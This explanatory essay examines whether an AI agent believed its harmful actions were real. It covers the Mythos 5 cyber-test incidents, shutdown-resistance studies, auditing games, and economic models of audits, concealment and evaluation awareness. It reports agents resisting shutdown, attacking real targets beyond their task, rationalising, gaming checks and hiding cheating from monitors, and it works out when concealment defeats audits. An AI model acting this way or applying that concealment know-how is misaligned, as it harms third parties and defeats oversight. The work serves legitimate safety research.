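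Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. When they told o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. This suggested that unclear priorities explained the behavior better than a wish to keep running. Ambiguity doesn't explain every case, however. Palisade replied with a larger study, *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), in which some newer models still interfered despite explicit instructions, one of them in up to 97% of runs in some versions of the test.

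Obeying a clear order doesn't prove that a model's motive was innocent. A model with a weak preference for avoiding shutdown might act on it when its instructions leave room and drop it when they don't. o3's obedience to the clearer instruction shows that whatever drove it was too weak to override a plain statement of priorities. Signs that should have mattered to a careful agent changed what Mythos 5 said but had little effect on what it did, which is harder to blame on unclear instructions.

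The supplier could use the same idea to test whether an ambiguous instruction led to the 412-euro posting. It could define "small differences" as those under 50 euros and change nothing else. An agent that had misunderstood the instruction should now leave the 412 euros open, but one that wanted the books to balance could still call the money a bank charge. Forbidding the posting would be a worse test, because an agent taking a shortcut might also obey a ban.

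### Asking the agent along the way

Anthropic also stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and collected the answers, to see what the agent would have said if interrupted. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Later the share fell below 25%, and for long stretches it was close to zero, even though the evidence had been getting stronger.

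Anthropic then varied who would supposedly read the answer. When the question invited a private note that the operators would not see, 27% of answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 13% otherwise. This result suggests dishonesty more than the others do, because the target was equally real in both cases, so at least some answers depended on the audience.

Another possible explanation for the private confessions is that the promise of privacy hinted that there was something to confess, and the model produced a confession because the question seemed to call for one. Anthropic found that phrasing affected the answers in general. An open question about what was going on often got a different response from a pointed one about the real internet. Most of the private answers still denied any harm.

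Mythos 5 also changed its answers when Anthropic pressed it. In cases where it had admitted a small chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead at 5%, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

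Anthropic reasons that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed. People sincerely change their minds under questioning, but they usually need a reason. Here the question contained no new information about the target, and the revised answer removed the objection to continuing. The internal research model, by contrast, at least partly conceded in every answer that its reading of the evidence had been biased when asked about it, and in 28% of answers it also changed its conclusion.

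An agent's answer to a follow-up question is a self-report that the model composes on the spot. It may reveal a doubt the agent already had, or the question itself may have created the doubt.

### AISI's investigation of its own incident

In a similar incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project during an AISI test and deceived people in the attempt. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, was more cautious about what the agent believed than Anthropic had been in July. It said that AISI could not yet be certain to what extent the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario, and that the analysis so far had produced mixed results.

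The agent's reasoning was also mixed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it wrote that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it concluded that the developers it dealt with there were part of the exercise. So "it thought it was in a simulation" may cover separate beliefs about the network, the website and the people, and evidence against one needn't affect the others.

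AISI's full results came out in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a transcript grows too long for a model to read, the agent writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack's next step and edited it to include between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer was an unrelated third party and that the attack would have real consequences. They then either let the agent continue, with simulated tools, or asked it about the situation.

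With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. A true rate below about 89% would produce this result less than one time in twenty. The researchers then added a section telling the agent outright not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results look more worrying than Anthropic's, where a one-line statement had stopped the original plan every time. The position of the text may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary that also described an attack in progress and listed the next steps. That would fit Anthropic's finding about recent reminders. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that limits on a task would normally appear in the instructions,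 not in a summary.

Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch was clearer with some questions than with others. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in Mythos 5 and two Claude Opus models, and little or none in the rest.

### Bad arguments in one direction

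Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds they considered plainly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial.

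Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusions that would let the agent finish its task influence how it reads the evidence.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it appears. The maintainer was a real person, so good arguments were available for that conclusion and only poor ones for denying it. An agent that was merely confused would therefore also make bad arguments for the false conclusion. The comparison with other models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. The researchers had another model review the tool results from 25 of these runs. It found that the results were evidence against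 any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only one.

AISI's re-runs were simulated, so an agent that said so was correct, whereas the same claim was wrong in the original incident. Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of these runs, so such doubts probably don't explain much of its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility so often that the researchers left that model out of this part of the study.

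AISI also built 100 other simulated exercises to see how often models would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 attempted the last stage of an attack in 60% of runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but they gave different reasons for holding back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are smaller, and a company comparing only outcomes might miss that risk.

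A rate measured by resampling depends on where the re-runs start, just as a success rate depends on which tasks it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed it from one particular point, it started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% figure applies only to an agent that has already reached that point, and most runs never do.

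### Reading activations

All the evidence so far comes from what the models did or wrote. Activations might provide another kind of evidence. Each layer produces thousands of them for every token, and researchers have several ways to try to interpret them.

The simplest is a *probe*. Researchers collect activations from two groups of examples, such as true and false statements, and a computer finds the weights that best separate them. If *h* is the list of activations at one moment, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe's score is

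$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The computer calculates the probe's score by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. A high score means that the activations resemble those from the first group. But if all the true statements in the examples were short, the probe may have learned to measure length rather than truth.

Anthropic mainly used two other tools. The *template lens* measures how closely the current activation resembles the average activation just before a given word across a large body of text. An activation might resemble those that usually precede "perhaps" even if the model goes on to write something confident. A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in a paragraph of text. Autoencoders learn to compress something and then rebuild it. Here, one network compresses the activation into the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation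 from it. The description can convey far more than a single word, but it can also contain fabricated details.

The template lens showed slight signs of uncertainty in Mythos 5. The sentences that called the surroundings simulated expressed no doubt, but activations at 11.6% of positions in them resembled those that precede words like "probably" and "perhaps", compared with 8.2% in similar text that Anthropic used as a baseline.

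The autoencoder's descriptions gave similar evidence. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in connection with 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real, though nothing in the nearby text did. In one case, the agent wrote about a simulated payment page, but the description referred to a real one.

The 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often such descriptions appear when a model really is in a simulation and has no doubts. Suppose they appeared 10% of the time in that case, because a network processing the word "simulated" often also represents its opposite. Someone who thought a hidden doubt and no doubt equally likely for a particular action would then be about 66% confident of a doubt after seeing such a description. If the rate were 2%, they would be about 90% confident.

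Anthropic also examined the activations behind 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its surroundings as simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions of the activations repeatedly referred to rationalising, for instance to building a justification for continuing. Anthropic suggests that these descriptions might simply summarise the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its actions were harmless. The internal research model's answers provide a slightly better comparison. The signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which that model said it wouldn't proceed against a real target and then continued anyway, and Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped.

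Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive, which seems right. They are most useful as a hint about where to look next, and a company shouldn't dismiss or defend an agent based on them.

### Which explanation fits

Bias is the best-supported explanation. Copies of Mythos 5 read the same evidence correctly when they saw it without the history, and Mythos 5's answers drifted away from the evidence as it worked. AISI found similar patterns in a separate incident. Anthropic also found that training could change the strength of the bias. It trained an unfinished version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the correct response is to accept failure. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. AISI suspects that training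 had favoured conclusions that help a model finish its tasks, though Anthropic found no single cause and saw no increase in biased reasoning as training went on.

Indifference partly explains Mythos 5's behavior. It continued despite enough doubt to stop a careful agent, which Anthropic calls recklessness. But in Anthropic's experiment, it changed course when told plainly that the target was real, which it wouldn't have done if it had not cared at all.

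The case for dishonesty is the weakest. It rests on the private notes, the contradictory answers and faint signals in the activations. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and strong bias could produce most of the same results without any lie. The effect of privacy is the main result that bias alone doesn't explain. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

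A sincere but biased justification can do as much damage to oversight as a lie. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is evidence that an agent's explanations can mislead the model that reviews them, and it is more direct than AISI's comparison of monitors.

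### Can behaviour validate a reading of activations?

A sceptic may doubt that activations offer independent evidence. To show that a probe detects a belief, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes, and they usually know this from what it said or did. A probe for forced balances might be trained on cases in which an agent posted an unsupported entry and later admitted it. It would learn what those cases have in common and could miss every agent that never admits anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda found it hard to decide which of a model's acts count as deception, and any detector built from those acts therefore has the same problem.

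This objection is serious, but it proves less than it seems to. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of hot and cold. They later came to trust thermometers over that sense because different thermometers agreed with each other and their readings fitted a successful theory of heat. People could come to trust readings of activations in a similar way if tools that work on different principles agreed. The tools haven't reached that point, and the agreement between the template lens and the autoencoder is a small step towards it, since both use the same activations and patterns in ordinary text.

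Readings can also predict behaviour that nobody used to build them. Suppose a supplier reads the ledger agent's activations at 02:30 in each of 100 re-runs and predicts which runs will post the 412 euros at 02:36. If the predictions are better than those of someone who has read the full transcript, the activations contain useful information, whether or not "belief" is the right word for it. Researchers can go further and alter the activations. If strengthening the pattern that supposedly stands for "this entry has no document" makes the agent leave the difference open, the pattern plays some part in the decision. Both methods still rely on behaviour as the test, but the behaviour is new and the prediction could have failed.

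### Auditing games

Researchers can also get around the problem by planting a flaw, so that someone knows the right answer. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted the systems that grade AI answers would rate highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and trained it not to reveal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Some of the successful investigators used a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, but the training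 data also helped a lot, and an outside auditor would seldom have it.

A game run by AISI and published in December 2025 had a less encouraging result. It tested ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team couldn't reliably tell which. Tests of the models' behaviour didn't distinguish sandbagging models from those that were simply weaker. A little extra training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

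*AuditBench*, a 2026 project by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, turned the game into a standard test with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and used an AI agent as the investigator. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't help the agent reach the right answer. The agent may not have used them at the right time, or may not have recognised what they showed. A human auditor could have the same problem when given a long list of activation readings without knowing which ones matter.

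These games show roughly how much a clean audit should lower suspicion. Suppose auditors find a planted flaw three times out of four and never raise a false alarm. If they examine the ledger agent and find nothing, a 5% suspicion that it forces balances falls to about 1.3%. But three successes among four teams are consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. At 20%, the suspicion would fall only to about 4%.

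The calculation also assumes that a real flaw is as easy to find as a planted one. Researchers usually plant a flaw through a short period of special training, which may leave unusually clear traces. An agent rewarded for finishing thousands of training tasks might gradually learn to force balances, and that tendency could be spread through the network and look much like ordinary diligence. The supplier could make the game more realistic by rewarding a copy of the agent for balanced books over many ordinary ledgers, then asking auditors to tell the copy from the original.

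## How checking an agent changes its behaviour

Suppose the finance manager notices that forced balances usually have vague memos, and asks the software supplier to train the agent to write precise ones. Next year's memos will all be precise, but only some will describe real bank charges. Others will describe invented ones, such as "account fee, second quarter", because the training rewarded precise wording. Looking for vague memos will then be a much less useful way for the manager to find unsupported entries.

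Checking an agent can change its behaviour in two ways. If developers use the results of a check in training, whatever passed the check becomes more common, even if the agent never knew about the check. An agent that expects a check can also take it into account while it works, as employees do. Economists have studied this behaviour in employees for about fifty years, and they disagree less than their best-known results suggest.

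### When more information helps an employer

In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmstrom (1979) considered an employer who sees how a job turned out but not how hard the employee worked. The employer might also have an imperfect sign of effort, such as how long a bookkeeper spent in the invoice archive. Holmstrom asked when a contract that uses this sign is better than one that pays for results alone.

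Let *x* be the result, *y* the extra sign and *a* the employee's effort. The sign is useless if, once the employer knows the result, effort makes no difference to how probable the sign is:

$$P(y \mid x, a) = P(y \mid x)$$

If effort affects results, a sign of effort is worth using, however noisy it is. Results also depend partly on luck, and a bookkeeper whose pay falls every time a supplier sends a wrong invoice will want a higher salary to compensate. Knowing how long the bookkeeper spent in the archive helps the employer tell bad luck from laziness, so the bookkeeper bears less of the risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring actions brings no gain if the employee doesn't mind risk, because the employer can then tie pay to results.

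Economists call Holmstrom's result the informativeness principle. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends it to cases where Holmstrom's mathematical method may fail and describes it as probably the most robust result in this area of economics.

### When seeing the actions makes things worse

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguishes information about an expert's action from information about its consequences. If an employer sees the action, an expert who cares about their reputation has a reason to ignore useful private evidence and do what a capable expert would be expected to do.

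Here is an example with invented numbers. Of the unexplained payments in a ledger, 70% are bank charges and 30% are refunds. Half of the bookkeepers always read the evidence correctly. The others read it correctly 60% of the time, and no bookkeeper knows which group they are in. If they all record their own reading of the evidence, 80% of the entries are right.

Now suppose the manager rates bookkeepers by reading their entries, without finding out which are right. Able bookkeepers write "bank charge" 70% of the time and the others 54% of the time, so the manager should put the chance that a bookkeeper is able at about 56% after "bank charge" and 39% after "refund". A bookkeeper whose evidence points to a refund therefore gets a better rating by writing "bank charge". Once they all do this, only 70% of the entries are right, and the manager can no longer use the entries to judge who is able.

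A manager who learned only whether each entry turned out to be right would not have this problem, because bookkeepers would do best to follow their evidence. In this example, seeing the entries as well would do no harm. Prat worked out exactly when seeing actions does harm, which depends on the kind of private evidence the expert has. The 2002 version of Prat's paper also shows that information about actions and about consequences can complement each other.

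The two results rest on different assumptions. Holmstrom's employer commits to a pay scheme in advance and can ignore a useless sign, so one more sign can't hurt. Prat's expert has no such contract and works for a reputation, and the employer can't promise to ignore what they see. *Information Sharing in Common Agency* (2011) identifies this inability to commit as the reason more information isn't always better. Both employers want to encourage effort, but Prat's also wants to find out who is able.

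A developer that fixes a training objective in advance is roughly like the employer in Holmstrom's model, while a manager who reads an agent's log each month and decides whether to keep using the agent is closer to the one in Prat's. But Holmstrom's model also takes the relation between effort and the sign of effort as given. If an employer starts paying a bookkeeper for time in the archive, and the bookkeeper can spend that time reading a novel, time in the archive will soon become a weaker sign of effort.

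Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that watching the consequences of an agent's actions can also hurt the employer when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose a large payment is 90% likely to be genuine. The employer would want it held because paying a fraudster would be so costly, but an agent rated on how often it turns out to be right would pay.

### Random audits of an agent that can hide evidence

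An AI agent differs from an employee in ways that matter for these models. Its developer can write any penalty into the training objective, while an employer's penalties are limited because an employee has limited money to lose and can refuse the job. But the agent may be able to alter the records of what it did. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) ask when random audits of such an agent work.

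The model has two players, a provider and an agent. The provider trains and runs the agent. It commits in advance to choosing at random, with fixed probabilities, among ways of evaluating the agent's work, and it sets the penalty for a violation. The agent understands these rules and chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it. Agents come in different types, and the provider doesn't know which type it has.

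Let *g* be what the agent gains from a violation, *c* what it spends on hiding it, *d* the probability that an audit still finds the evidence, *S* the penalty and *q* the probability of an audit. A violation is worth *g* − *c* − *qdS* to the agent on average. To deter the agent, the provider therefore needs

$$q \geq \frac{g - c}{d\,S}$$

for every amount of hiding that the agent could choose. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation, and an audit finds an unhidden one with probability 0.9. By spending 4 on hiding it, the agent can reduce that probability to 0.3. The harder case for the provider is the hidden violation, which requires *q* to be at least (10 − 4)/(0.3 × *S*), or 20/*S*. With a penalty of 2,000, it is enough to audit 1% of tasks. If spending 4 would erase the evidence completely, however, *d* would be zero, and no penalty or number of audits would deter this agent.

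Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits deter every type of agent under three conditions: the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance whether it faces an audit, and the provider can impose a large penalty instead of just withholding the reward for the task. The second condition matters because an agent that knows which tasks won't be audited can misbehave only on those and avoid the penalty. If the agent in the example could find out at a cost of 2, it would gain by doing so whenever the provider audited less than 80% of tasks, however large the penalty. An agent therefore has the most reason to find out about audits when they are rare and the penalty is severe.

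### Why more audits can catch fewer violations

If the provider can't raise the penalty far enough, more auditing has two effects. It deters some agents, and it gives the rest more reason to hide what they do. With a penalty of 20 and the same chances of finding evidence, a second agent that gains only 7 from a violation would behave like this:

| | Audits of 30% of tasks | Audits of 60% of tasks |
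|---|---|---|
| Agent that gains 7 | Violates openly; 27% chance of detection | Follows the rules |
| Agent that gains 10 | Violates openly; 27% chance of detection | Violates and hides it; 18% chance of detection |

With 100 agents of each kind, doubling the audits halves violations from 200 to 100. Detected violations fall further, from 54 to 18. The extra audits were worthwhile here, but counting only detected violations would overstate their effect. Gans and Holden also show that each remaining violation can do more harm to third parties, because hiding it may involve doing more damage.

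The model also explains some of what happened in the Hugging Face incident, in which agents tried to deceive a check that didn't exist. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The grader gave credit only for a correct flag, so an agent that stopped earned nothing. Disqualification, the penalty the agents expected, would also have left them with nothing, so an unauthorised attempt could never leave an agent worse off than stopping. Agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing left to lose. According to Gans and Holden, the evidence of the main violation mostly withstood the attempts to alter it, but the other two conditions failed.

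One remedy is to give agents credit for stopping to report a problem. If the ledger agent's training rewards only closed items, then when no document explains a difference, the agent can earn a reward only by forcing the balance. If reporting the difference also earns some credit, an agent that forces the balance gives up that credit, even when nobody detects what it did. Leniency after a violation is harder to design. A small penalty for agents that admit a violation encourages them to admit it, but may be too small to deter the violation.

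*AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Market Business News) points out that the model makes predictions and doesn't measure how deployed agents behave. The model's weakest point is probably the penalty. A large negative number in a training objective affects an agent only through training. If the agent violates the rules on 5% of tasks and the provider audits 1%, an audit will coincide with a violation about once in 2,000 tasks. The agent may learn little from so few examples, however large the penalty. Gans and Holden accept that a nominal penalty may not change which action an agent prefers.

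An experiment from the same month suggests deterrence may often matter less than a clear instruction. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models 20 small coding tasks in an isolated environment, which kept a record of every action where the agents couldn't reach it. The agents that cheated nearly always recognised the conflict in their reasoning, and a third of them considered whether anyone would catch them. A threat of review deterred only one of the models in the study's planned comparison, while one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them, with or without pressure to pass. The tasks were short, though, and the reminders given to Claude Mythos 5 had less effect the longer it worked after reading them.

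What auditors check affects an agent's behaviour, as well as how often they check. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model reports how much each of several factors influenced a decision, such as whom to hire, and auditors check the factors in proportion to their reported importance. Under this rule, the model does best to report that no factor mattered, because auditors then check nothing. Similarly, a manager who checks only the entries that the morning note describes as uncertain gives the agent an incentive to describe none as uncertain. Checking some of the other entries at random would reduce this incentive.

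### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

The agent discussed so far weighs its chances of being detected, but training can produce much the same result without any such strategy. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A teacher who marks only answers will reward the method, and the pupil will use it again on 13/36, crossing out the threes and wrongly getting 1/6.

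In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training language models on school maths problems. *Outcome supervision* rewards a correct final answer, and *process supervision* rewards correct steps. Both produced similar numbers of correct answers, but getting the steps right required either feedback on the steps or feedback from a model that had learned to imitate it. With the team's best methods, 3.4% of correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

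Developers have since used both process supervision and rewards for correct answers. In 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* reported that training with some 800,000 human judgements of individual steps gave better results on harder problems than judging answers alone. But in early 2025, DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly by rewarding correct answers. It reported that intermediate steps were difficult to judge and that using a model to judge them invited reward hacking. Later that year, for its DeepSeekMath-V2 model, it went back to judging the reasoning in proofs, because a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct proof.

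A step in a proof is right or wrong whether or not the model relied on it, so a grader can reward correct steps and get better proofs. When a bookkeeping agent writes "I am posting this because the bank charged a fee", it is making a claim about why it acted, which a grader usually can't check. Rewarding such explanations for looking good will produce more good-looking explanations, whether or not they are true. The agent's supplier could safely reward ledger entries that cite the right document, but it should be much more careful about rewarding the agent's explanations of why it made them.

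In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The penalty reduced cheating at first, but with enough training the model went on cheating and stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

A model penalised for shortcuts that show up in its written reasoning can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Taking fewer may mean getting fewer answers right, while leaving out a mention often doesn't lower the score. Training reinforces whichever change raises the score, so the model can learn to conceal shortcuts without planning to.

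Such a penalty also makes clean reasoning less informative. Suppose the manager initially estimates a 5% chance that the agent took a shortcut, and the agent never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If an agent trained without the penalty leaves 10% of its shortcuts unmentioned, reasoning that mentions none lowers the estimate to about 0.5%. If an agent trained with the penalty leaves 40% unmentioned, the estimate falls only to about 2.1%. The clean text is the same in both cases, so the manager needs to know how the developer trained the agent to tell which figure applies.

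*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that monitoring itself can pressure agents to communicate in secret codes if the overseer's constraints conflict with the agents' objectives. That is possible, but reading a transcript doesn't change the model that wrote it. The pressure comes when developers use what they read to train the model, or when an agent expects a reader and has something to gain from misleading that reader.

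### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so test results are weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real work.

The size of the effect depends on how often the agent suspects a test, both when it is in one and when it isn't. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests, always behaves well when it does, and wrongly suspects a test 5% of the time on real work. If it misbehaves in 1% of all tests, it misbehaves in 10% of those it doesn't recognise. On real work it would then misbehave about 9.5% of the time, nearly ten times the rate in the tests. If the agent instead passed all of 300 tests, only about 30 of them would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions would be about 10%, not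 1%.

Developers can estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested by searching its written reasoning, but this gives only a minimum, since the model may not write down its suspicion. Suspicion also doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents in the cybersecurity incidents wrote that their targets were simulated and attacked them anyway, so a test can also make an agent look worse than it would be in real use.

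*Gemini 4 Argon*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Google's model is much more aware of evaluations than its predecessors, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results. In one test, the model considered tampering with a compiler and decided against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." It behaved well, but its stated reason would apply only where it expected researchers to be watching. This is also a fairly pure case of Prat's conformism, because the model did what it thought a good model should be seen to do.

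An agent's awareness of being tested affects tests of ability and tests of conduct differently. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that an agent can conceal a capability but can't fake one it lacks. Passing a difficult test therefore shows that the agent can do the task, while failing may show only that it didn't try. In tests of conduct, good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because any sufficiently capable agent can behave well for the length of a test.

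To solve this, an evaluator has to draw finer distinctions rather than set harder tests. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), an evaluator can't tell two agents apart if they match on every distinction the evaluator draws, and an agent that can draw the same distinctions can imitate the other exactly. Suppose a reviewer checks only whether each entry cites a document. An agent that cites an irrelevant document every time it forces a ledger to balance will look just like an honest one, however difficult the ledgers are. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to check something more, such as whether the document supports the amount.

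### Tests that look like work

If the agent can't tell a test from real work, it can't save its good behaviour for tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses this case. Unlike Gans and Holden's provider, the provider in this paper can't punish the AI system at all. It can only simulate the task and hide from the system whether the task is real. A misaligned system then either misbehaves in some of the tests, which exposes it, or behaves well on real tasks too because any of them might be a test. With enough tests, the provider can make either effect as strong as it likes.

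An agent that forced the balance in 10% of difficult ledgers, for example, would have only about a 0.5% chance of not doing it in any of 50 such tests. The supplier could build the tests from real ledgers of past months, add a difference that no document explains, and send them through the same software with the same instructions as ordinary work. A convincing test is easier to build for bookkeeping than for a cyberattack on a power station, but it still takes care, because a bank's website that never changes or a supplier who never answers email might reveal that the task is a test. Chen and colleagues find that the tests can still expose a misaligned system if it has partial information about whether a task is real, but not if it can always tell.

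### Keeping some evidence out of training

Evidence also stays more reliable if nobody rewards the agent for how that evidence looks. Written reasoning that has never been penalised is better evidence than reasoning a developer has trained to look clean, and the same goes for activations and the results of re-runs. Hiding something in its reasoning can also make an agent perform worse. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that it then does worse on hard tasks.

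Developers can still spoil such evidence without training on it directly. Suppose a supplier trains ten versions of the ledger agent. All of them force balances, but each has a 40% chance of passing a review of its reasoning, so the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. If the supplier releases a version that passed and reports only that review, the customer learns almost nothing. The customer also needs to know how many versions the supplier reviewed and what happened to the others.

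A developer can still act on misconduct that it finds in this way. If the reasoning shows that an agent called 412 euros a bank charge because open items earned no credit, the developer can change how it awards credit without penalising the reasoning. It can then read the next version's reasoning to help check whether the change worked. If the developer had penalised the sentence instead, training would push the agent to drop the sentence even if it still forced the accounts to balance, so the sentence's absence wouldn't show that the misconduct had stopped.
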